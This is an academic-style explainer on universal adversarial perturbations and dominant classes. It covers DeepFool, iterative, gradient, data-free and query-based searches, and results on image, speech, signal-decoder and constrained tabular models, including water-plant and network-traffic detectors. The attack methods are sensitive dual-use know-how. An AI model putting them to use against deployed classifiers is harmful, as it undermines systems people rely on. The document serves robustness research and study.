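# Universal adversarial perturbations and the exclusion of dominant classes

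## Classifiers, decision boundaries and small perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small change that makes a machine-learning classifier mislabel most of its inputs. It is computed once, as a list of numbers that is added to every photograph or sound recording, and people barely notice the difference. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced such perturbations for image classifiers. They found that most of the altered images received one of a few labels, which they called dominant, although their search had no preference among the wrong labels. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same pattern in a model that recognises spoken commands. When they repeated the search with the dominant class forbidden, other classes became dominant.

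The weakness behind these attacks is older than deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that hardly perceptible changes also fool deep image networks, and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that these networks are vulnerable because they are close to linear. In both papers the attacker computes a separate change for each image, while the single change for all images came in 2016. Vadillo and colleagues posted the first version of their study of dominant classes in December 2020 and published the journal version in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2022. Image researchers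 were studying the same effect in those years. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021) treats the dominant label as a "pseudo-target" that the search arrives at by itself, and *FG-UAP* (2022) calls the effect "label dominance".

### Scores, regions and boundaries

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and computes one score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score:

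k̂(x) = argmaxₖ fₖ(x),

where fₖ(x) is the score of class k. Most neural networks finish with a softmax function, which turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, and the label is the same with or without it.

Every possible input is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the input. The recordings in the speech experiments hold 16,000 numbers each, so they are points in a 16,000-dimensional space. The decision region of a class is the set of points that receive its label. A decision boundary is the surface where two labels tie for the highest score, and the normal is the direction perpendicular to that surface. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), explains that the shortest path across the boundary runs along the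 normal. A step in any other direction moves partly along the boundary, so it must be longer to cross.

If each score is a linear function of the input (weights wₖ times the coordinates, plus a constant), the geometry is exact. The region around an input is a polyhedron with flat faces. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the distance from an input with label a to the surface where a ties with another class b:

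distance = |f_b(x) − f_a(x)| / ‖w_b − w_a‖₂.

The numerator is the gap between the two scores at x. The denominator is the rate at which the gap closes as x moves along the normal, so a class with a much lower score can still have a nearby boundary if the gap closes quickly. Their ratio is the length of the shortest step to the boundary, which points in the direction w_b − w_a.

A deep network's scores are not linear, and its decision boundaries are curved. DeepFool, the algorithm from the 2015 paper, handles this by repeatedly approximating the boundaries as flat and taking a step. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) gave experimental evidence that the regions are connected, which means that a continuous path inside the region joins any two points with the same label. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) examines whether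 a loop drawn inside one region also bounds a surface inside it. For perturbations, how close the boundaries are to inputs matters more than their overall shape. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that boundaries lie close to natural inputs within large subspaces, across architectures and datasets, so the small perturbations that change a label are probably not confined to a few directions.

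### A toy classifier

A classifier with two input coordinates and three classes is enough to show most of what matters. Its scores are

- A = 0
- B = 2·x1 − 1
- C = x2 − 1

The classifier predicts class A where x1 is below 0.5 and x2 is below 1. The line x1 = 0.5 separates A from B, and the line x2 = 1 separates A from C. Three inputs, all labeled A, serve as the dataset. The score gap between A and B closes at a rate of 2 per unit of movement, and the gap between A and C at a rate of 1, so the formula divides the first gap by 2 and the second by 1.

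| Input | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (−0.1, 0.2) | 0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.1, −0.2) | 0 | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

For the input (0, 0), the shortest step to B is (0.5, 0). It ends on the boundary, where A and B tie, so an attacker has to go slightly further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore lengthen the DeepFool perturbation, the sum of all its steps, by 2%.

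In the row for (−0.1, 0.2), class C has the higher score (−0.8 against −1.2), but B is nearer (0.6 against 0.8) because B's score rises twice as fast.

### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change r that an attacker chooses so that x + r gets a different label from x. Two norms are standard here for measuring its size. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4. In the toy classifier, the distances in the table hold under both norms because each normal runs along one axis. The perturbation budget is the largest size, under a stated norm, that the attacker may use. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such norm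 measures human perception perfectly, so a budget only approximates how large a change can be before people notice it.

In the 2016 image experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 or an ℓ∞ norm of 10. Each limit was about 4% of the average image's corresponding norm, which was about 50,000 for ℓ2 and 250 for ℓ∞. In the speech experiments, the recordings had values from −1 to 1 and the ℓ2 limit was 0.1, which allows a change of about 0.0008 per value when spread evenly over 16,000 values.

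Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such slight changes can matter. Suppose a score is linear in n coordinates, with weights of average magnitude m, and an attacker shifts every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the score. The score rises by ε·m·n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however large n is. With enough coordinates, tiny shifts can therefore change the score a lot. They tested this on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. A shift of a quarter of the pixel range raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The shift is visible but leaves the digits readable.

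Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations because its effects on the score mostly cancel. The harm depends much more on a perturbation's direction than on its size. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on a small digit-classification network, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

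### What the attacker is after, and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the input gets any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gets the label the attacker chose beforehand. Carlini and Wagner describe untargeted attacks as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest. For the toy input (0, 0), the closest wrong class is B, at a distance of 0.5. The decision boundaries determine this label without the attacker choosing it, and dominant classes raise the same issue on a larger scale.

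Under NIST's definition, an attacker with white-box access knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send queries and read the outputs. Gray-box access covers the cases in between. DeepFool needs the gradients of the scores (how each score changes with each input coordinate), so searches built on it are white-box. Once a universal perturbation has been found, applying it takes one addition per input and no access to the model.

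A perturbation transfers when it also fools a model it wasn't computed for, which lets an attacker target a black-box model without access to its internals. Transfer can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks that differed only in the width of their layers. Adversarial examples computed for the wider network caused a 20.3% error rate in the narrower one, compared with 6.6% in the other direction.

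### One perturbation for many inputs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation by two conditions. Let μ be the distribution from which natural inputs come. A vector v is universal if

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, and
2. P( k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ.

The first condition limits the p-norm of v to at most ξ. The second requires v to change the label with probability at least 1 − δ, so if δ = 0.2, v must change the label of at least 80% of inputs. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) notes that no natural cutoff separates universal perturbations from other perturbations, so δ must be chosen. The paper adds that universal perturbations differ technically from standard ones only in using one vector for all inputs.

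Researchers cannot observe the probability in the second condition directly, so they estimate it with the fooling rate, the share of test inputs whose label changes when they add v. Papers differ on which inputs they count. The 2016 paper counts all images, so an image the model first misclassified counts as fooled if its label changes, even to the correct one. Vadillo and colleagues count only recordings that the model first labels correctly. Their model gets 85.52% of the test recordings right, so this excludes about one in seven. Comparing fooling rates across the two papers is therefore risky, even apart from their different data and models.

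In the toy classifier, v = (0.55, 0) moves (0, 0) and (0.1, −0.2) into B but leaves (−0.1, 0.2) in A, so the fooling rate is two in three. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.55 can fool all three inputs, because (−0.1, 0.2) is 0.6 away from its nearest boundary. With v = (0.61, 0), all three move into B.

### Three meanings of "most likely class"

Talk of excluding "the most likely class" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity has real consequences for what an experiment tests.

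"Dominant class" can mean the class the model predicts for an input before any perturbation, which is A for all three toy inputs. Every untargeted attack already excludes this class, because the attack fails on any input that keeps its label.

It can also mean the runner-up class, which has the second-highest score for one unperturbed input. That is C for (−0.1, 0.2) and B for (0.1, −0.2), while the two tie at (0, 0). Perturbations tailored to single images often change the label to the runner-up or another high-ranking class. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, collected 289,244 adversarial examples that had transferred between seven image models. In 71% of cases the new label was among the five classes that the model had ranked highest for the original picture, and in 59.6% it was among the top three. These mistakes were plausible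 and varied with the picture. For example, the models mostly labelled pictures of dogs as other breeds of dog.

The dominant class is the wrong class that receives a large share of the inputs under a universal perturbation. It depends on the perturbation and the whole set of inputs, so it cannot be determined from one input's scores. In the toy example, the dominant class under v = (0.61, 0) is B, and even (−0.1, 0.2), whose runner-up is C, is classified as B. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw something similar with a universal perturbation for GoogLeNet, an image network. They drew an arrow from each image class to the label that most of its images took on under the perturbation. The arrows fell into separate clusters, and most arrows within a cluster led to the same label.

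Vadillo and colleagues apply class exclusion to the dominant class. They use the same list of excluded classes for every input, and the search may not step towards the boundaries of those classes. It can still step towards the boundary of an input's runner-up class unless that class is on the list.

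## How one perturbation is found that works on many inputs

The search from the 2016 image paper takes the inputs one at a time, uses DeepFool to find a short step that changes the input's label, and adds that step to a running total. Class exclusion restricts each of these steps.

### DeepFool: a short step for one input

Let x₀ be an input with label a. DeepFool starts at x = x₀ and repeats four operations until the label changes:

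1. For every other class j, compute the score gap f'_j = f_j(x) − f_a(x) and its gradient w'_j = ∇f_j(x) − ∇f_a(x).
2. Treat each gap as a linear function of the input, so that the distance formula for flat boundaries applies: |f'_j| / ‖w'_j‖₂.
3. Pick the class l with the smallest distance.
4. Move x by (|f'_l| / ‖w'_l‖₂²) · w'_l, which is the shortest step to the flattened boundary.

For the toy input (−0.1, 0.2), DeepFool picks B because its boundary is nearer. The gap to B is −1.2 with gradient (2, 0), so the step is (1.2/4) · (2, 0) = (0.6, 0). The toy scores are linear, so one round is enough.

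DeepFool takes more rounds when the boundary is curved. Suppose an input is a single number x and class A leads class B by (2 − x)² − 1, so the nearest tie is at x = 1. From x = 0, DeepFool takes steps of 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025 and arrives at 0.9997, still just inside A. Lengthening the total by 2% moves the input across the boundary. DeepFool can also overshoot. If A's lead were 1 − x² and the search started at 0.5, the first step would be 0.75 and would end at 1.25, past the tie at 1.

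Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call DeepFool greedy and do not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, many DeepFool perturbations still fooled the network when shortened to about 90% of their length, and many were not perpendicular to the boundary. Adding a step that projects the perturbation onto the boundary's normal reduced the median ℓ2 norm from 0.15 to 0.10 but increased the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. DeepFool remains attractive because it is quick, usually needing fewer than four rounds on good image classifiers.

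### Adding the steps up

The 2016 search by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with v = 0 and passes over a set of inputs x₁, …, x_m. At each input xᵢ it does the following:

- If xᵢ + v already has a different label from xᵢ, it moves on.
- Otherwise it runs DeepFool from xᵢ + v, adds the resulting step to v, and projects the sum back into the budget.

After each pass, the search computes the fooling rate on the m inputs and stops when the rate reaches the target 1 − δ. The projection replaces v with the nearest vector inside the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, it shortens v without changing its direction, while under an ℓ∞ budget it reduces any coordinate whose magnitude exceeds ξ to ξ and keeps its sign. The search needs no human labelling because it compares the model's label for each perturbed input only with the model's label for the clean input.

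Here is one pass on the toy classifier, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.61 and the 2% lengthening included in each step.

| Input | Position with current v | Distance to B | Distance to C | Step added | v afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 | (0.51, 0) | (0.51, 0) |
| (−0.1, 0.2) | (0.41, 0.2) | 0.09 | 0.8 | (0.092, 0) | (0.602, 0) |
| (0.1, −0.2) | (0.702, −0.2) | already in B | – | none | (0.602, 0) |

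All three inputs are now in B. If the search starts with (−0.1, 0.2), DeepFool returns (0.612, 0) and the projection shortens it to (0.61, 0). This vector moves all three inputs into B without another step.

Early steps also affect which boundary is nearest for later inputs. A fourth input at (−0.4, 0.4) lies 0.9 from B and 0.6 from C, so without v, DeepFool would send it to C. Adding v = (0.51, 0) moves the input to (0.11, 0.4), which is 0.39 from B and still 0.6 from C, so the search pushes it towards B. One step towards B therefore makes further steps towards B more likely, even though nothing in the algorithm favours B.

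The loop may never reach its target. With a budget of 0.55, which is too small to fool all three inputs, the projection returns v to (0.55, 0) on every pass. Practical versions therefore cap the number of passes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues look for a perturbation that is small enough and fools enough inputs, but they do not try to find the smallest.

### What the 2016 search achieved

They tested the search on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images, ten per class on average, and measured the fooling rate as the share of 50,000 other images whose label changed.

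| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ budget 10 | Fooling rate, ℓ2 budget 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The fooling rates on the 10,000 images used in the search were within 2.4 percentage points of the rates on new images, so the perturbations did not depend on peculiarities of those 10,000 images. A search using only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still produced a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

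Random noise was much less effective, as in the tests on single images. Random vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on about 10% of the images, while a universal perturbation of the same norm fooled it on about 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random vector would need a norm of around 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image.

A network can have many different universal perturbations. "Universal adversarial perturbations" describes five for GoogLeNet, each computed with the images shuffled in a different order. They looked similar, but the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. A single run therefore finds only one of many possible perturbations, and any conclusion drawn from it, including which class is dominant, may depend on the order of the images.

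Later researchers have had trouble matching the original rates. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reran the 2016 algorithm with 10,000 images and the same ℓ∞ budget. They got 75.4% on VGG-16, close to the original, but 55.0% on GoogLeNet and 57.4% on ResNet-152. With 500 images, GoogLeNet's rate was 15.9%, about half the original. Differences in model weights, image preparation or the number of passes could each explain part of the gap. The 2016 figures are best treated as rates that a careful run can reach.

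### Gradient ascent on the average loss

Most current searches drop DeepFool. They use a loss L, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the original label, and look for the perturbation that makes it largest on average:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + v), yᵢ), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ.

Here yᵢ is the model's label for the clean input. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the softmax probability of yᵢ. At each step the search takes a batch of inputs, averages the gradients of their losses with respect to v, moves every coordinate of v by a fixed amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips v to the budget. This takes one gradient per input, whereas DeepFool needs one for every class it considers. Each step is chosen only to raise the loss, not to cross a particular class boundary, so there is no list of candidate classes to remove one from, and excluding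 a class would require a different loss.

*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) points out that because cross-entropy has no upper limit, one image with a very high loss can dominate the average. Suppose there are 100 images. A perturbation that gives one of them a loss of 1,000 and the others a loss of 0 has an average loss of 10. A perturbation that cuts the original label's probability to 1% on every image is far better at fooling the model, but its average loss is only 4.6. The remedy is to cap each image's loss. With a cap of 9, the averages become 0.09 and 4.6, so the search selects the second perturbation.

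Maximizing even a capped loss does not necessarily maximize the fooling rate. In the toy classifier with an ℓ2 limit of 0.605, the average cross-entropy is highest at about v = (0.596, 0.102). This vector uses some of its allowed length to raise C's score, and the input (−0.1, 0.2) is still classified as A. The vector (0.605, 0) has a slightly lower average loss (0.963 against 0.970) but fools all three inputs.

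Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, found a further weakness in the sign step. They give an example with two successive gradients, of which four coordinates are

- (−0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70)
- (1.00, 0.02, 0.30, −0.01)

Their sum is (0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69), so changing the first and last coordinates would affect the loss most. But the signs are (−1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), which add up to (0, 2, 2, 0), so those two coordinates do not move. Signs cancel like this when gradients vary a lot between batches, as they do with small batches. Large batches give steadier gradients, but Liu and colleagues argue that they tend to lead the search to sharp peaks of the loss, where a perturbation works less well on images outside the search than on those in it. Their method takes a series of trial steps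 with small batches, adds up the gradients from those steps, and then takes the sign of the sum.

Other methods deliberately make the search harder. AT-UAP, from 2022, first shifts each image slightly to make the model more confident in the image's label, then updates the perturbation to overcome that added confidence. Zhang and colleagues adjust the model's weights as well as the images. For each batch, they take ten small steps in the weights to lower the loss, then ten in the images, then one step in v to raise it. They keep the changes to the weights and images within limits that widen during the search. The resulting perturbation has to work against many slightly different versions of the network.

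Their reruns compare these searches under an ℓ∞ budget of 10, with each perturbation tested on the network it came from.

| Search | GoogLeNet, 10,000 images | GoogLeNet, 500 images | ResNet-152, 10,000 images | ResNet-152, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | 55.0% | 15.9% | 57.4% | 18.0% |
| Plain gradient ascent | 86.1% | 55.4% | 90.3% | 18.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 88.5% | 68.1% | 92.9% | 43.0% |
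| AT-UAP | 92.6% | 80.6% | 92.1% | 80.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 93.3% | 88.1% | 92.9% | 83.9% |

The newer methods improve on plain gradient ascent mainly by finding a perturbation that generalizes from few images. On ResNet-152, they add up to 65 points with 500 images, but less than three with 10,000. They also take longer. On VGG-16, plain ascent took 28 minutes, while Zhang and colleagues' method took 2 hours 21 minutes.

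Progress seems to have levelled off where data is plentiful. Across five networks, Zhang and colleagues report an average fooling rate of 95.92% for their method and 94.98% for their rerun of Liu and colleagues' method, for which Liu and colleagues had reported 95.93%. Differences of one percentage point between recent methods therefore mean little. The average for the 2016 algorithm, taken from the original paper, is 82.46%. Although the comparison is a good guide to the search methods, all five networks date from 2012 to 2015, so it is a poor guide to the weaknesses of current vision models.

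### A direction from a single formula

The methods so far build v over many steps. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) compute a direction in one step from the gradients at the clean inputs. Their models recover transmitted bits from a noisy signal, but the derivation applies to any smooth enough loss. They smooth their own loss by averaging it over random noise.

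Let qᵢ be the gradient of the loss at input i, and let β bound how fast the gradient can change. Moving a distance α along a unit vector u then changes the loss by at least

α·uᵀqᵢ − βα²/2.

The best distance is α = uᵀqᵢ/β, which guarantees a gain of (uᵀqᵢ)²/(2β). The average guaranteed gain over N inputs is uᵀΣu/(2β), where

Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢqᵢᵀ

is the second-moment matrix of the gradients. The unit vector that maximises this is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue. (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had analysed the normals of decision boundaries in a similar way in 2016.)

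The derivation lets each input have its own α, which may be negative, but a universal perturbation adds the same vector to every input. If half the gradients are (1, 0) and the other half are (−1, 0), the formula gives the direction (1, 0), but moving that way raises the loss for half of the inputs and lowers it for the other half. The formula also relies on gradients at the starting points, which can poorly predict how the loss changes further away. For the toy inputs with plain cross-entropy, it gives the direction (0.90, 0.44) because C still competes with B near the starting points. A perturbation of length 0.61 in that direction fools two of the three inputs.

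The formula nevertheless did well on the signal decoders. In one test, a decoder called CrossMPT failed on about one block of bits in 1,500 without interference, and on one in 1,200 with random noise of the permitted size. It failed on one in 200 with a universal perturbation found by gradient ascent, and on one in 160 with a perturbation in the formula's direction. The formula also did slightly better than gradient ascent in the paper's other tests at that signal strength. Gradient ascent can in principle find any perturbation within the permitted size, so it probably stopped before reaching the best one.

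### When inputs have to obey rules

Any small change to a photograph gives another valid photograph, as long as the pixel values stay in range. A loan application is different, because its debt, income and debt-to-income ratio have to agree. Network traffic and sensor readings from a water plant have similar constraints, and a perturbation that breaks them is easy to detect.

In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest perturbation v that changes the label of every training input xᵢ while satisfying the constraints g(xᵢ + v) ≤ b. They turn each requirement into a penalty with its own weight. The search alternates between updating v and raising the weights of the requirements that v still violates. Each update uses all the inputs together because, they argue, the 2016 algorithm's one-at-a-time updates swing back and forth when different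 inputs need opposite changes.

Nishad and colleagues tested their method on five datasets. Each search used inputs from a single class, and an attack counted as successful only if the altered input obeyed the rules. On new inputs the success rate was 75.4% for traffic from medical devices, 58.3% for other network traffic, 49.6% for a water treatment plant, 12.2% for a water distribution system and 2.9% for loans. The 2016 algorithm scored 4.4% on the other network traffic and 0% on the remaining four datasets. The zeros are weak evidence against that algorithm, because it does not try to follow the rules and may have changed many labels in ways that did not count. The difference in speed is easier to interpret, with the newer method taking 2.6 to 18.5 seconds and the 2016 algorithm taking 284 to 883. For the two water systems, the rules were inferred from regularities in normal readings,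 so a successful attack passed a statistical check but may not obey the physics of the plant.

### Searching without training data

An attacker may have a copy of the model but none of the images it was trained on. Early data-free searches fed the network random noise z instead, and looked for the perturbation that makes its internal activity as large as possible:

maximise the average of Σᵢ log ‖Aᵢ(z + v)‖₂,

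where Aᵢ is the output of the network's i-th layer. The idea is that abnormally large activations drown out the features of whatever image the attacker later adds v to. This objective contains no labels at all, so it can succeed completely without changing a single prediction. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* moved closer to the goal by making the model's outputs with and without v as dissimilar as possible.

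In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) attribute much of the remaining weakness to the noise, which contains nothing that resembles an object. They noticed that the perturbation itself contains patterns that the network classifies as objects. DenseNet-121 classified one of their perturbations as a safe, and pieces cut from it as brain coral, a puck and a slot. Their search therefore adds noise to the current perturbation, cuts out ten random regions, enlarges each to full size and uses them as training images. It rotates, rescales or shuffles them for variety and gives more weight to those the perturbation affects least.

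On five standard networks, the resulting perturbations had an average fooling rate of 89.95%, compared with 70.88% for an earlier method that used only noise and activations. The new rate is about six points below that of the best searches that use real images. Lee and colleagues used ImageNet training images to choose the method's settings, so it is not entirely free of data.

Lee and colleagues also note that dominant labels appear in gradient searches and in searches without data. The order in which the 2016 algorithm visits inputs can strengthen the effect, as in the toy example with the fourth input, but it cannot be the main cause.

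### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can only query the model and read its scores cannot compute gradients directly but can estimate them. The attacker changes one coordinate of v by a small amount h, measures the change in the average loss, and divides by h. A complete estimate needs one measurement for every coordinate, plus one at the starting point. For a search set of 100 recordings with 16,000 values each, a single gradient takes about 1.6 million queries.

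Rando, Traoré and colleagues (2025), in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences*, name universal perturbations as an application of methods that reduce the number of measurements needed. Their algorithm makes a complete estimate only occasionally. In between, it corrects that estimate with measurements on a few inputs along a few random directions, which are perpendicular so that no two measure the same thing. They derive a total number of measurements that still grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so large images require many.

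Evolutionary searches do without gradient estimates altogether. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, keep a population of candidate perturbations and score each one by

misclassification − λ · max(0, ‖v‖ − ε),

so a candidate loses points only for the part of its size that exceeds ε. They repeatedly draw small groups at random and let the best of each group become a parent. Each coordinate of a new candidate comes from one of two parents with equal probability, and a few coordinates then get new random values. The limit ε shrinks from one generation to the next, and the search regularly switches to new images so that the population doesn't adapt to one batch.

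After 64 generations, the perturbation reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%, ResNet-50's from 76.1% to 30.9%, and that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from 81.1% to 58.2%. These drops imply fooling rates of at least 42%, 59% and 28% among images that each model first labelled correctly. The budget differs from the one in the gradient experiments, so the lower rates do not by themselves show that evolution is the weaker search. In a run that Wang and colleagues illustrate, though, evolution mostly made an already disruptive pattern harder to see. The misclassification score rose only from 0.52 to 0.55 over the 64 generations, while the noise became much fainter.

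## Dominant classes and how they are measured

The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted labels change, whatever the new labels are. Two perturbations could each fool a network on 80% of ImageNet images, one by spreading those images over hundreds of labels and the other by giving nearly all of them the same label. To detect dominant classes, researchers also have to look at the new labels.

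### The label graph

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew their graph for GoogLeNet from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each label is a point, with an arrow to the label that GoogLeNet gives most of its images when the perturbation is added. In each separate component of the graph, most arrows lead to a single label.

The large number of arrows pointing to some labels is more surprising than the graph's split into components. A class has at most one majority label, so at most one arrow leaves each point, and graphs of this kind usually split into components even when the arrows are random. If the arrow from each of 1,000 classes pointed to a random label, there would typically be a handful of components, but the label with the most arrows would receive only about five or six.

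The graph makes the label changes look more orderly than they are. An arrow looks the same whether 51% or 100% of a class's images moved to the new label, and a class whose images scatter over many labels has no outgoing arrow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also removed isolated points to make the full graph readable. They did not report what share of images any dominant label received, so the graph shows only that some labels dominate.

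### Attractor classes and dominant classes

Vadillo and colleagues supplied the missing definitions. Let v be a universal perturbation, K the number of classes and k̂(x) the model's label for x. They use two probabilities:

- p_j = P( k̂(x + v) = j, given that k̂(x) ≠ j )
- t_ij = P( k̂(x + v) = j, given that k̂(x) = i )

So p_j is the share of inputs from outside class j that end up in j, and t_ij is the share of inputs from class i that do. (Their text describes i as the true class, while their formula uses the model's label. The two agree in their experiments, which count only recordings that the model first labels correctly.)

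Class a is an attractor class for class i if t_ia ≥ α. Class b is a dominant class if p_b ≥ β. Alternatively, b is dominant if it is an attractor class for at least a share ζ of the other K − 1 classes.

The thresholds α, β and ζ must all exceed 1/(K − 1), the share each wrong class would get if every input changed its label and the errors spread evenly. This share is 9% for 12 classes and 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000. Vadillo and colleagues require all three thresholds to be at least 1/3 because they are interested in much stronger concentration.

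An invented example with five classes and 100 inputs per class shows how a class can be an attractor without being dominant. Each row gives the labels that the inputs of one class receive under v.

| Original label | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 41 | 0 | 55 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 60 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |

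B is an attractor for A because 60% of A's inputs move to B. But B receives only 64 of the 400 inputs that started in other classes, so p_B is 16%, and it is an attractor for one of the four other classes, or 25%. Both percentages are below a third, so B is not dominant on either test. E receives 170 of 400 inputs, or 42.5%, and is an attractor for three of the four other classes (B, C and D), so it is dominant on both tests.

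The two tests for dominance can disagree. Suppose that one of 12 equally common classes receives 34% of the inputs from four others and none from the remaining seven. It is an attractor for four of the 11 other classes, which is enough to make it dominant, although its p_j of 12% is too low for the other test. Both tests can also miss a class that receives every error. If a class receives 30% of the inputs from every other class and there are no other errors, it is an attractor for none of them, and its p_j of 30% is still too low.

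This happens because both probabilities include the inputs that v fails to fool. A weak perturbation therefore cannot have a dominant class in the formal sense, however concentrated its errors are. Counting only the fooled inputs avoids the problem. In the table, 246 inputs change their label, and 170 of them (69%) change to E. *FG-UAP* uses a related measure, the dominance ratio, which is the share of predictions that fall into the k most frequent classes. Work on generator networks, which produce perturbations on demand, counts how many labels are needed to cover most of the predictions.

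"Dominant" also has a looser meaning in the image literature. A label with arrows from only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would still be a conspicuous hub in the GoogLeNet graph.

### Ten perturbations for a speech model

Vadillo and colleagues tested for dominant classes on the Speech Command Dataset, which contains short recordings. Their model sorts these into 12 classes: ten command words ("yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go"), "silence", and "unknown" for everything else. The model cuts each recording into 99 overlapping frames of 20 milliseconds and summarises the frequencies in each frame with 40 numbers. A small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer then classifies the 99 × 40 table. They added the perturbation to the raw waveform, before any of this processing.

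The model classified 85.52% of the 4,890 test recordings correctly. Its accuracy varied a lot by class, from 66% for "unknown" to 99.5% for "silence", with "left" at 90%.

Their search is a variant of the 2016 algorithm. It shuffles the recordings before each pass and keeps a DeepFool step only if the step raises the fooling rate on the whole search set. That set had 1,200 recordings, 100 from each class, so no class was overrepresented. The search had an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and a limit of five passes. They ran it ten times without excluding any class.

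The table below gives each perturbation's fooling rate on the test recordings that the model labelled correctly before perturbation, and the share of fooled recordings that the model assigned to each of three labels. The last column gives p_j for the leading label, calculated from these figures and the model's accuracy on each class.

| Perturbation | Fooling rate | To "left" | To "unknown" | To "up" | p_j of leading label |
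|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3% | 91% | 7% | 1% | 46% |
| 2 | 35.3% | 45% | 50% | 3% | 19% |
| 3 | 41.3% | 87% | 10% | 2% | 39% |
| 4 | 38.5% | 59% | 38% | 1% | 25% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 90% | 5% | 4% | 38% |
| 6 | 30.1% | 17% | 78% | 2% | 25% |
| 7 | 32.5% | 3% | 0% | 92% | 33% |
| 8 | 34.0% | 6% | 91% | 1% | 33% |
| 9 | 41.1% | 93% | 3% | 2% | 42% |
| 10 | 41.9% | 94% | 1% | 3% | 43% |

"Left" or "unknown" was the most common wrong label for nine of the ten perturbations, and perturbations 2 and 4 split the errors between the two. The exception was perturbation 7, which sent 92% of the fooled recordings to "up". For every perturbation, two labels accounted for about 95% or more of the errors, compared with 18% if the errors had been spread evenly over the 11 wrong classes.

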